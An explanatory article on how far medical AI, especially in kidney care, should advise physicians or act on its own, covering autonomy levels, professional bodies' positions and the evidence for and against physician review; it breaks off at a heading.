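# Decision support or autonomy: medical AI and physician control in the specialties

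## What decision support and autonomy mean in medicine

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that interprets clinical data, such as scans, blood results or written notes, for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Developers present most of it as decision support, which informs or advises a clinician, who then makes the decision. (United States law defines the term more narrowly.) Some systems are autonomous, meaning their output takes effect without a clinician approving that case. Physicians, developers and regulators disagree about how far medicine should move toward autonomy. Some hold that physicians must stay in control of every decision, and others that AI should come to decide alone. An intermediate position is limited delegation, which lets software act alone on a defined task, within set conditions and with rules for handing the case back to a person.

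The disagreement touches every specialty, but it is especially easy to follow in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease, because so much kidney care consists of reading numbers and adjusting drugs or machines in response. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, estimate that 10–13% of adults worldwide have chronic kidney disease (CKD), kidney damage or reduced kidney function lasting more than three months. Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a fall in kidney function over hours or days, which physicians usually detect from a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear.

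A physician is "in the loop" when a physician must approve each AI output before it takes effect. Physician control is the authority and the practical ability to accept, change, refuse or stop what the software proposes or does. A physician with eighty drafted orders to sign in ten minutes is in the loop but has very little control. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US physicians, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which, as the law and consulting firm Manatt explains, stresses that AI enhances human intelligence and does not replace it. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* likewise describes AI as an "augmenting tool" that complements human judgment. These descriptions express what the AMA wants AI to be and do not establish what any given product may do.

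### Accuracy, authority and responsibility

The accuracy of medical AI is a separate question from who authorises an action and who is responsible for the result, though arguments about medical AI often confuse the three. For example, a hospital might use a very accurate model only to colour numbers red on a chart, but let a crude rule cancel prescriptions without anyone checking.

Studies of accuracy mostly report sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients have AKI and a program reaches 90% on both measures. It flags 90 of the 100 patients with AKI, but also 90 of the 900 without it, so half of its alarms are false. Whether that is good enough depends on what the program does when it flags a patient. If it only sends a message, clinicians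 spend some time reading false alarms, but if it stops a drug, 90 patients lose a treatment unnecessarily.

Neither figure measures whether patients end up healthier. The usual test is a randomised trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or whole wards by chance to care with or without the software, so that a difference in outcomes can fairly be attributed to the software. Accurate software can still do poorly in a trial. Thongprayoon and colleagues attribute the limited clinical impact of prediction models in nephrology largely to the gap between estimating risk and delivering the coordinated care that has to follow.

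A medical AI system's authority depends on what it is permitted to do. For example, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting a set of hospital orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. The levels differ even if the text of the order is the same and the software is right equally often in both cases.

The AMA treats the three matters separately in its non-binding framework for agentic AI, released on 13 October 2026. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework directs providers to establish what clinical function the software performs, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. The AMA would divide responsibility according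 to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who never saw a case would therefore carry less responsibility than the hospital that chose to let the software act. The AMA's central principle connects accuracy to authority by holding that software should earn clinical authority through evidence, but somebody must still decide to grant that authority.

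### Five levels, from showing to managing

The labels "autonomous" and "not autonomous" are too coarse for software that can prepare an order, wait for a signature and then carry out the order. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels instead.

| Level | Name | Who puts the action into effect |
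|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A clinician; the software only presents information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A clinician, who is free to ignore the advice |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software, once a clinician has authorised that case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software, within preset limits and without approval of that case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software, over time, adapting what it does |

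A hospital case illustrates the differences. A woman of 70 takes ibuprofen for pain after a hip operation. Ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through the kidneys, and over two days her creatinine rises from 0.9 to 1.4 milligrams per decilitre.

At A0 the software plots her creatinine on a chart that also marks the day she started ibuprofen. The ward physician has to notice the pattern and work out what it means. At A1 the software also displays a message saying that her creatinine has risen by more than half since she started ibuprofen and suggesting that the physician consider stopping the drug. A physician who agrees still has to open the drug chart and cancel the prescription. At A2 the software drafts the cancellation, perhaps with a replacement painkiller, and the physician reads the draft and signs, changes or deletes it.

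At A3, the software acts under conditions set in advance. Suppose the hospital's drug committee has specified an adult on an ordinary ward who is taking a painkiller of this class, whose creatinine has risen by at least 50% within a week, and who has not had a kidney transplant. When a patient meets these conditions, the software cancels the next dose and notifies the physician. At A4, the software manages her medicines for the whole stay, revising the plan as results come in. It stops the ibuprofen, orders another blood test for the morning, lowers the dose of a second drug that the kidneys clear, and raises it again as her creatinine falls.

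One difference between the levels is what happens if the physician is busy and does nothing. The woman keeps taking ibuprofen at A0 to A2 and stops at A3 and A4.

A level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, mentions inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. The hospital's choice of setting determines whether such a tool works at A2 or A3. The level can also vary from case to case. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for systems that act alone on some cases and advise on others.

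### The two boundaries

Liu and Liu put most weight on two of the steps. One is the step from A1 to A2, which they call the action-enablement boundary, where software begins to prepare orders that a computer can execute. This step matters even though a physician still decides, because agreeing with the software takes some effort at A1 but only a click at A2, while disagreeing still takes thought. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which rules out signing without looking. Whether a workflow belongs at A2 thus depends on how people use it as well as how the vendor designed it.

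The delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, is where software starts to act without anyone approving the individual case. A committee has approved the whole class of cases beforehand, but no clinician considers this patient before the drug is stopped. How much that matters depends on the drug. Thongprayoon and colleagues point out that decisions about kidney-damaging drugs in AKI depend on the patient's trend, competing priorities and the care setting, as well as on estimated risk. If the woman were taking gentamicin, an antibiotic that can also injure the kidneys, for a bloodstream infection, stopping it automatically could endanger her life. The autonomy level would be A3 with either drug, so it is a poor measure of danger.

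Some arrangements fall close to the line. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older ten-level scale of automation, which includes a level at which the user has a set time to veto the machine's next action. In the hospital case, the system would stop the ibuprofen at six o'clock unless the physician objected. This seems to be A3 by Liu and Liu's wording, because silence is not explicit authorisation.

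A pilot in Utah is designed to cross the boundary. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system from the company August AI that authorises refills of existing, non-controlled prescriptions for stable adults. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. At first, licensed prescribers review each refill before it reaches the patient; in later phases they review refills only afterwards. That change in the timing of review would move the system from A2 to A3, even if the software stayed the same.

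Clinicians seem to make the same distinction. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting an AI tool from delegating part of a workflow to it, although the interviewers had not introduced this distinction in their briefing.

### A proposal among several

No regulator or professional body has to use these levels. Liu and Liu apply them to real systems and invented scenarios to illustrate how to classify, but these examples don't establish that any system is reliable or that delegation is safe. They want independent researchers to check whether different people assign the same level to the same system, whether the scheme is workable, and how it affects care. They also don't treat higher levels as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

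Other papers number their levels differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also classifies software mainly by how much authority it has to act, and warns against reading a higher level as a better design. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* has four tiers, and its tier 0 contains the tasks that a physician must not delegate at all, whereas A0 is the most modest use of software. Readers therefore need to know which scale is being used to interpret "level 0" or "level 2". *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends replacing single labels with separate reports of what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable.

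The informal terms are no more settled. Writers often use "human on the loop" for a person who supervises software and can step in, rather than one who approves each output. But in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) uses the phrase for an agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, which seems much closer to A2.

A scale of formal authority does not fully capture a system's influence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* observes that nominal advice can carry great weight when clinicians routinely defer to it, when it determines who gets a treatment, or when the institution makes it hard to deviate. If every physician on the ward stops ibuprofen whenever the message appears, the message in effect determines treatment, even though the system is classed as A1. Physician control therefore has to include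 the practical ability to depart from the advice. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful, and it considers simply requiring a human in the loop insufficient.

### Rules, prediction models and language models

The levels describe what software may do, but how it works also matters, because people cite studies of three quite different technologies as evidence about "AI".

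The oldest form of decision support is the fixed rule. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe early systems as expert knowledge written as if-then rules for a narrow domain. Under international kidney guidelines, for example, AKI is present if creatinine rises by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to one and a half times its usual level within seven days. The woman on ibuprofen meets both conditions. The same results always produce the same alert, and anyone can read the reason for it. But a rule ignores anything not written into it, and Thongprayoon and colleagues criticise alerts of this kind for missing the clinical context and for tiring clinicians until they stop paying attention.

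A prediction model learns patterns from past patients' records. It might estimate a 30% chance that a patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next two days, before the patient's creatinine level has changed. Someone must choose the probability that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms, so the model's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on that choice. Both may also worsen when the model is used on patients unlike those in its training records.

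Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on text that can answer open-ended clinical questions. An LLM can read the surgeon's notes, connect the ibuprofen with the creatinine and explain the link. It can also produce a fluent explanation that is wrong, and its answer to the same question may vary. Developers now build agents by connecting LLMs to records, calculators and other tools. In an example from Dinc and Ardic, an agent told to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment retrieves the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule. Dinc and Ardic would still require a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions.

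A sophisticated agent can therefore work at A2 while a one-line rule works at A3. A study's findings apply only to the technology and level it tested. A randomised trial of a creatinine rule that messages physicians is evidence about that rule at A1. It does not show whether an LLM that reads the whole chart would give better advice. Similarly, an LLM's high score on written cases is weak evidence for letting it stop drugs on its own.

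## The case for keeping physicians in control

Most of the organised case for physician control comes from physicians' professional bodies. These bodies resist software that carries out a clinical decision without a physician's agreement, but they don't oppose AI itself, and their members use it heavily. In a survey that the AMA (2026) published in March, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, mostly to summarise research and write clinical notes. More than three-quarters believed that it improves their ability to care for patients.

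### The nephrologists' starting assumption

The American Society of Nephrology, a US society of kidney specialists, convened a workgroup to propose how nephrologists should use AI. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, Tangri, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues (2025) set out the workgroup's position, which rests on "the physician always being in the loop" and on the goal of benefiting patients with kidney disease. They call this a foundational assumption. They review what AI can do for chronic kidney disease, acute kidney injury, dialysis and transplantation, and they describe many technical problems, but they don't test the assumption by comparing care that a physician approves with care that software delivers alone.

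The scope of "always" is also unclear. Read strictly, it means that a physician approves every output. Yet Tangri and colleagues also hope that AI in intensive care will improve continuous dialysis, which cleans the blood around the clock, by "dynamically adjusting parameters" to suit each patient. A machine that changed its settings every few minutes could hardly wait for a physician to approve each change. They don't specify who would approve the adjustments, so a reader could take the ASN position to require approval of each case or something looser.

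As government hospitals in India began to use AI in dialysis, several specialists spoke to the newspaper Deccan Herald. Arun Kumar J, a consultant nephrologist, said, "AI can inform the decision, but it does not make it." Kishan A, also a nephrologist, credited AI with predicting complications and reducing manual work in dialysis centres, but thought that it "requires constant human oversight".

### What the American Medical Association has asked for

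The AMA adopted its first policy on AI in 2018. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, a report to the association's trustees had explained its choice of words a month earlier. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a member of the AMA board, spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". Because "augmented intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" share an abbreviation, readers may not realize that when the AMA welcomes "AI", it means software that assists a physician.

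The association's policies became much more detailed in 2026. In June, delegates to its annual meeting decided that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", as the AMA put it. They opposed letting health insurers use autonomous or semiautonomous AI in place of a physician to decide what to cover. They also called for regular audits of insurers' software, and for physicians to be able to see the evidence behind clinical advice.

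In a separate action, the same delegates told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management. The tools would have to fit into a physician-led team, preserve continuity of care, come with auditable data on safety and efficacy, and work "at the direction of the treating physician". Setting terms for autonomous tools seems to be a considerable concession, since the other policy rejects autonomous decisions. A physician might "direct" a refill service by signing each refill, or by enrolling stable patients in it and checking the results every month.

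In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit organisation for digital health, published a statement on what physicians are for. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities:

- keeping patients' trust and making decisions that fit their goals and circumstances
- exercising clinical judgment when evidence and risks conflict
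- shaping new models of care, including which tasks must stay with physicians
- making sure that technology is safe, effective and fair in use
- looking after the profession and training its next generation

The two organisations wrote that their objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was less flexible when interviewed about the statement for Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*: "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." He was answering an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argued that AI working alone may soon give better care than physicians do.

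The October framework on agentic AI moved further towards graded authority. As Kallur reports, the AMA accepts that "authority and oversight can evolve" with evidence, performance and risk. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, and said this drew a "clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. The two positions are compatible because denying software a physician's licence is narrower than denying it any authority to act. For example, a hospital could let unlicensed software stop a painkiller under rules that licensed physicians wrote. The AMA appears to have settled that a physician must be in charge of the care, but it is less definite about whether a physician must approve each output.

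Other physicians take similar positions. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says AI should have a supportive role. In radiology, the commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026), from a laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors", though it makes an exception for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. The commentary is one laboratory's opinion and doesn't represent the position of any radiology society.

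### The professional interest

Physicians could lose income, status and perhaps jobs if software took over their decisions, and the AMA says its purpose is to represent them "with a unified voice". In its survey, 85% of physicians wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI. These statements are therefore best read partly as bargaining positions.

The AMA's interest shows most clearly where its claims go beyond software. TechTarget reports that in August the AMA asked physicians to define which tasks must stay with them and not pass to other health practitioners. In June the AMA also described physicians as "uniquely qualified" to lead care teams. Neither claim follows from any limitation of AI. Showing that a human must look at the patient doesn't show that a physician must, and in a dialysis unit a nurse will often do it.

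Physicians have a professional interest in keeping control, but their arguments should still be judged on their merits, and some support for human control comes from outside the profession. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes recent polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human conducted a final review.

### What the arguments could justify

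People use "physician control" for three different arrangements. The strictest is case approval, in which a physician approves every output and the software stays at A2 or below. Under general supervision, which is looser, a physician or a hospital committee sets the conditions, monitors the results and can stop the software, but nobody reviews each case beforehand. This allows A3. The weakest is a human relationship alongside the software, in which the software makes the decision and a clinician explains it, listens to the patient and notices if something is wrong.

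Supporters of physician control rely mainly on five arguments: missing context, patients' values, accountability, trust, and unusual patients. They often treat these as one argument, although each justifies a different amount of control.

### What the record leaves out

A clinician in the room can see and hear things that are missing from the record. Suppose a man on haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood three times a week, misses several sessions and arrives swollen with fluid. His record contains the absences, his weight and his blood pressure, and software might reasonably recommend longer sessions. His nephrologist asks what happened and learns that the daughter who used to drive him to the clinic has moved away, so he needs transport more than a new prescription.

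Gaps of this kind are common in kidney care. Tangri and colleagues report that dialysis providers still don't collect enough information on patients' social and economic circumstances, and haven't fully connected data from outside the clinic to in-clinic treatment. Kishan A warns that AI may miss sudden or rare complications in dialysis.

*Beyond autonomy* makes the same point about tests of AI. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation, but by text, with unlimited time and no real patients. A physician would also use the patient's appearance, tone of voice and breathing, which a typed conversation leaves out. The result is therefore good evidence of how well AMIE reasons from words but weak evidence of how well it would do at the bedside.

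The commentary's other main example is weaker support for physician control than the commentary suggests. Researchers at Stanford built a diagnostic system from the best available AI agent for each subtask, such as interpreting laboratory results. It reached the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, whereas a system of individually weaker agents that worked together better reached 77.4%. This is a reason to test complete systems and not just their components. But the experiment compared one AI system with another, so it is not in itself a reason to have a physician approve a system's output.

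The argument that software lacks context supports requiring approval of each case only if the person approving has met the patient or spoken to someone who has. A nephrologist who signs orders from an office, using the same record as the software, has no additional information. The missing fact must also be able to change the decision, which is more likely for a dialysis prescription than for a reminder to repeat a blood test. Software could also obtain some of this context by asking the patient, for example, how he gets to the clinic. Clinicians overlook things too, and Arun Kumar acknowledged that AI sometimes detects "a trend that is not obvious at first glance".

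### Choices that depend on what the patient wants

Many treatment decisions have no medically correct answer until someone knows what the patient cares about. For example, the kidney failure risk equation, an established formula, might use an 82-year-old man's test results to estimate that his advanced chronic kidney disease has a 40% chance of progressing to kidney failure within two years. He could have surgery now to prepare a blood vessel for dialysis, or he could decide against dialysis and have only his symptoms treated. Dialysis might give him more time, but he would spend much of it in a clinic. A better formula might change the estimate to 35% or 50%, but he would still have to decide whether the chance of living months longer is worth the time away from home.

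Whyte says that a physician "who understands their individual needs" should guide patients' care. In an older AMA article, *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, a speaker named Israni gives a related warning. She compares some medical AI to hunger programmes that maximised calories per acre but left people with poor diets. Kidney care software could similarly keep every patient's blood count within its target range without making patients feel any better.

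This is a strong argument, but strictly it supports the patient's authority, not the physician's. Physicians have no special knowledge of how much a patient values his days at home, and some will substitute their own preferences. Tangri and colleagues list as a limitation of models built on physiological data that they can't account for physicians' preferences about when to start dialysis in intensive care. It might equally be a limitation of the physicians, if two of them would treat the same patient differently for reasons unrelated to him.

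Some value judgments also belong to society. Tangri and colleagues worry that AI used in transplantation could direct help towards the patients most likely to do well and away from those at highest risk. A surgeon who approves one match at a time can't settle whether scarce kidneys should go where they will last longest or where the need is greatest. That choice requires a public rule, which software or people could then apply.

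For major choices, the argument requires that the patient talk the decision through with a clinician and agree to it each time. It has less force for small adjustments within a plan the patient has already accepted. Even stopping ibuprofen involves a trade-off, because a woman recovering from a hip operation needs pain relief to walk, but she may be content to let others manage that.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

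Arun Kumar told Deccan Herald that responsibility lies with the clinician, so "the final call has to come from us". He was describing a moral and professional duty, which only partly overlaps with legal liability. A physician who answers for a decision can explain it to the patient or family, accept blame, and practise differently afterwards. Software can generate an explanation or an apology, but it has no reputation or licence to lose.

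When an insurer's software refuses to pay for a treatment and nobody answers for the decision, the patient may not learn why it was made or whom to challenge. Whyte complained that physicians and patients "are left in the dark" when insurers don't explain such refusals, and the AMA wants a physician with the right expertise to review them.

KFF reports that leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose member boards license US physicians, want to govern AI through existing medical accountability, with physicians answering for their use of it. In October the federation began work on recommendations for AI systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision.

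Someone needs to be accountable, but that doesn't by itself require a physician to approve each case. A hospital's drug committee that lets software stop ibuprofen under set conditions can answer for those conditions, explain them to a patient, and change them if they cause harm. This arrangement fits well with how the AMA's own October framework divides responsibility.

A physician's approval can even weaken accountability. A physician who signs eighty drafted orders in ten minutes is formally responsible for decisions she hasn't really made. Anoop M Gowda, another of the nephrologists who spoke to Deccan Herald, said it remains unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the system is responsible when a patient does badly.

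In November the AMA asked for two legal changes, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient, and physicians to be protected if they decline to use AI or follow its advice. The first request fits the principle that responsibility should match control, since physicians can't inspect software for hidden defects. The second is harder to reconcile with the claim that physicians are responsible for the final decision, because a broadly worded law could leave nobody accountable if a physician ignored correct advice and the patient died.

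The argument for physician control supports general supervision by a named person or committee with the power to stop the software. It supports having a physician approve each case only where the physician has enough time and information to make a real decision.

### Trust over years of care

Kidney disease often lasts for decades. People with a transplant take anti-rejection drugs for as long as the new kidney works, and people on haemodialysis see the same staff several times a week. A patient who trusts those staff is more likely to admit skipping tablets or to agree to a frightening operation. In an article about Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing, Whyte called trust the foundation of medicine. Gowda emphasised that patient care relies on human interaction. In the AMA's survey, 40% of physicians were equally concerned and excited about AI, and the patient-physician relationship was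 among their main worries.

The evidence for this argument is mostly about attitudes. The polling KFF describes indicates that people are more willing to accept AI when a human checks it. It doesn't measure whether patients then take their tablets more reliably or keep their kidneys longer. Attitudes may also change as people get used to the software.

A patient can trust a nurse who knows her well while software adjusts her drug doses, if she has agreed to this and can reach the nurse when she is worried. The argument from trust therefore supports a human relationship alongside the software. It supports having a physician approve each decision only if the patient wants that check and the physician actually reviews the decision. Telling patients that a doctor reviews everything, when the doctor just clicks through a list, would exploit their trust.

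The professional bodies also accept some contact between software and patients. Tangri and colleagues approve of chatbots that teach patients how to manage peritoneal dialysis, a form of dialysis that people do at home, and of software that translates material for speakers of other languages.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

Prediction models trained on narrow data can be less accurate in other settings, a known problem in kidney care. Tangri and colleagues note that developers of intensive care models often use past records from a single institution, and that data on transplant patients are scarce and scattered. Gowda raises the same concern about India, where hospitals may use systems trained largely on data from Western populations.

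The problem varies from one model to another. Tangri and colleagues also describe Klinrisk, a model that uses routine blood and urine tests to predict whether CKD will get worse. Researchers, including Tangri, have tested it on more than 5.8 million people. Its area under the curve was 0.80 to 0.88, which means that if you randomly pick one person whose disease worsened and one whose disease didn't, the model gives the higher risk to the first person 80–88% of the time. This ability, called discrimination, doesn't guarantee good calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk actually get worse.

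Both can deteriorate as treatments and patients change, which engineers call performance drift. Suppose a new drug halves the rate at which CKD worsens. A model trained on older records will still predict 30% for patients whose true risk is now 15%. Even an attentive nephrologist is unlikely to notice, because she sees one patient at a time and a patient staying well would not surprise her at either figure. To detect the error, someone has to compare hundreds of predictions with outcomes. Tangri and colleagues recommend regular updates, quality control and standard procedures for maintaining models, all of which are forms of general supervision.

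Case approval does help when a patient is visibly unusual. Muscle produces creatinine, so a man who has lost both legs will have a lower creatinine level than other men with the same kidney function, and software that relies on creatinine will overestimate how well his kidneys work. A physician who sees him will understand this at once. A programmer could write a rule that refers such patients to a physician, but it would work only if someone had anticipated the problem and the amputation was in the record.

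### If software became more accurate than physicians

Two of the five arguments, those about missing context and unusual patients, are largely about accuracy. They would weaken considerably if software made better decisions than physicians in ordinary practice. A fair comparison already includes the errors that come from missing information. If the software still did better, its advantages would outweigh, on average, what physicians learned from seeing the patient.

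An average can still hide a group that does badly. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are typical and 100 unusual:

| | Typical patients (900) | Unusual patients (100) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides correctly | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| Physician decides correctly | 810 (90%) | 80 (80%) | 890 (89%) |

The software is more accurate overall but much less accurate for the unusual patients. If the hospital could identify those patients in advance and send them to the physician, the total would rise to 935. The argument from unusual patients would then support physician control only for those patients, with the rest left to the software.

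The argument from values would be unaffected, because accuracy in predicting outcomes doesn't determine which outcome a patient should prefer. Somebody would still need to answer for decisions, although this could be the hospital that chose the software. The argument from trust would hold for as long as patients want a person involved. Whyte seems to rely on similar considerations when he denies that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, which he calls an art. But these arguments don't require a physician to approve every dose or scan.

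The argument for having physicians approve each case also depends on their ability to recognise the software's mistakes. If a physician replaced the software's answer with her own whenever they disagreed, the accuracy of the final answers would fall to her own level.

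## The case for AI that decides without a physician

Some advocates of medical AI think a physician's review will eventually do more harm than good. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) argue that AI working alone will probably give better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Whyte was answering this essay, published in *JAMA* in August, when he insisted on keeping physicians in the loop. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and his son Neal runs an online clinic.

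The essay is about cognitive work, such as reaching a diagnosis, and leaves surgery and other physical procedures to people. Its argument has three steps:

1. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks. Its lead will grow as models improve and as physicians who rely on them lose skill.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, a physician who corrects it tends to make the result worse.
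3. AI alone may therefore become the best care for such tasks. Axios quotes the forecast that it will likely be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

The third step also needs an assumption that the first two don't supply, namely that doing the tasks better makes patients healthier.

### Evidence on the five tasks

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reviewed studies published since January 2024 that compared physicians with AI. The table gives a leading comparison for each task, taken from summaries of their essay in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

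| Task | Comparison | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information from patients | Favourable ratings for eliciting complaints, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| Working out possible diagnoses | Correct diagnosis ranked first, complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Choosing diagnostic tests | Average cost per case, 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines | Optimal recommendations, 461 real cases | 77.1% | 67.1% |
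| Managing chronic disease | Median time to the right insulin dose, 32 patients | 15 days | More than 56 days |

In the first comparison, Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, and physicians rated the interviews. AMIE scored highest on every part of history-taking that Emanuel and Baker-Butler report, though only half of its ratings for taking a family history were favourable.

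The diagnostic comparison used OpenAI's o3 model, and the 20 physicians saw only some of the cases given to o3. This difference can't explain the gap in accuracy, because even if o3 had been right on every case the physicians didn't see, it would still have been right on about half of the cases they did see.

A Microsoft system that selected diagnostic tests reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, and at lower cost. But the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A physician in a clinic would look things up, so the result probably overstates the difference in practice.

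The treatment study is the most persuasive of these because it involved real patients. An AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, questioned patients in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients and could read the recommendations, but their choices were optimal less often than the AI's, by about 46 cases in 461.

Some studies don't favour AI. According to Medical Economics, physicians matched or beat AI at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and in cases with atypical features. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and colleagues dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models may well do better, but several models in the studies that favour AI are out of date too.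 Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Most critics attack the first step, mainly because so few of the studies involved real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel concedes that only a few studies took place in real clinics. He says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment discourages such tests. That may explain why the evidence is limited, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

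Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when given "a curated set of facts". But he questions how AI would get those facts, since patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

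Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's symptoms. One of them reported "the worst headache" of a patient's life, a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, as a "bad headache". They argue that a patient who had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life.

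This criticism is fair, because the study doesn't show that frightened or confused patients would describe themselves well. The actors who spoke to AMIE weren't ill either. The Cedars-Sinai study is a better answer to Wachter because the AI questioned the patients itself.

Sumant Ranji, also at UCSF, disputes the assumption that better performance means better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that hospitals have often improved measurable steps in care without improving patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The LLM was used for decision support, so the result is weak evidence of how autonomous AI would perform, but it shows why the ratings and diagnostic scores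 in the table can't substitute for patients' outcomes.

In *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (The Blaze, 2026), an internist complains that no study in the essay is a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial across several centres with hard end points. It is reasonable to ask for hard clinical end points, such as deaths or hospital admissions, but unrealistic to ask for blinding, because a patient can usually tell whether a physician is in the room.

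### When corrections add errors

A physician's review of an AI's answers helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI were right 99.9% of the time, physicians who overruled it would introduce mistakes more often than they caught them.

Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 answers. She corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers.

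| Software's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 20 | 98.0% |

With these invented rates, her review stops helping once the software is right about 96% of the time. If she intervened only when she had very good reason, her review would still help at higher levels of accuracy. The real rates have to come from studies. Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where they were worse. They also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

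Every error counts equally in the table, but some do more harm than others. A physician who prevents one fatal overdose may do more good than harm, even if she also needlessly changes twenty prescriptions for mild painkillers.

Even if the second step is correct, it counts only against having a physician approve each case. The argument doesn't apply to general supervision, because that doesn't change individual answers.

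### The insulin trial

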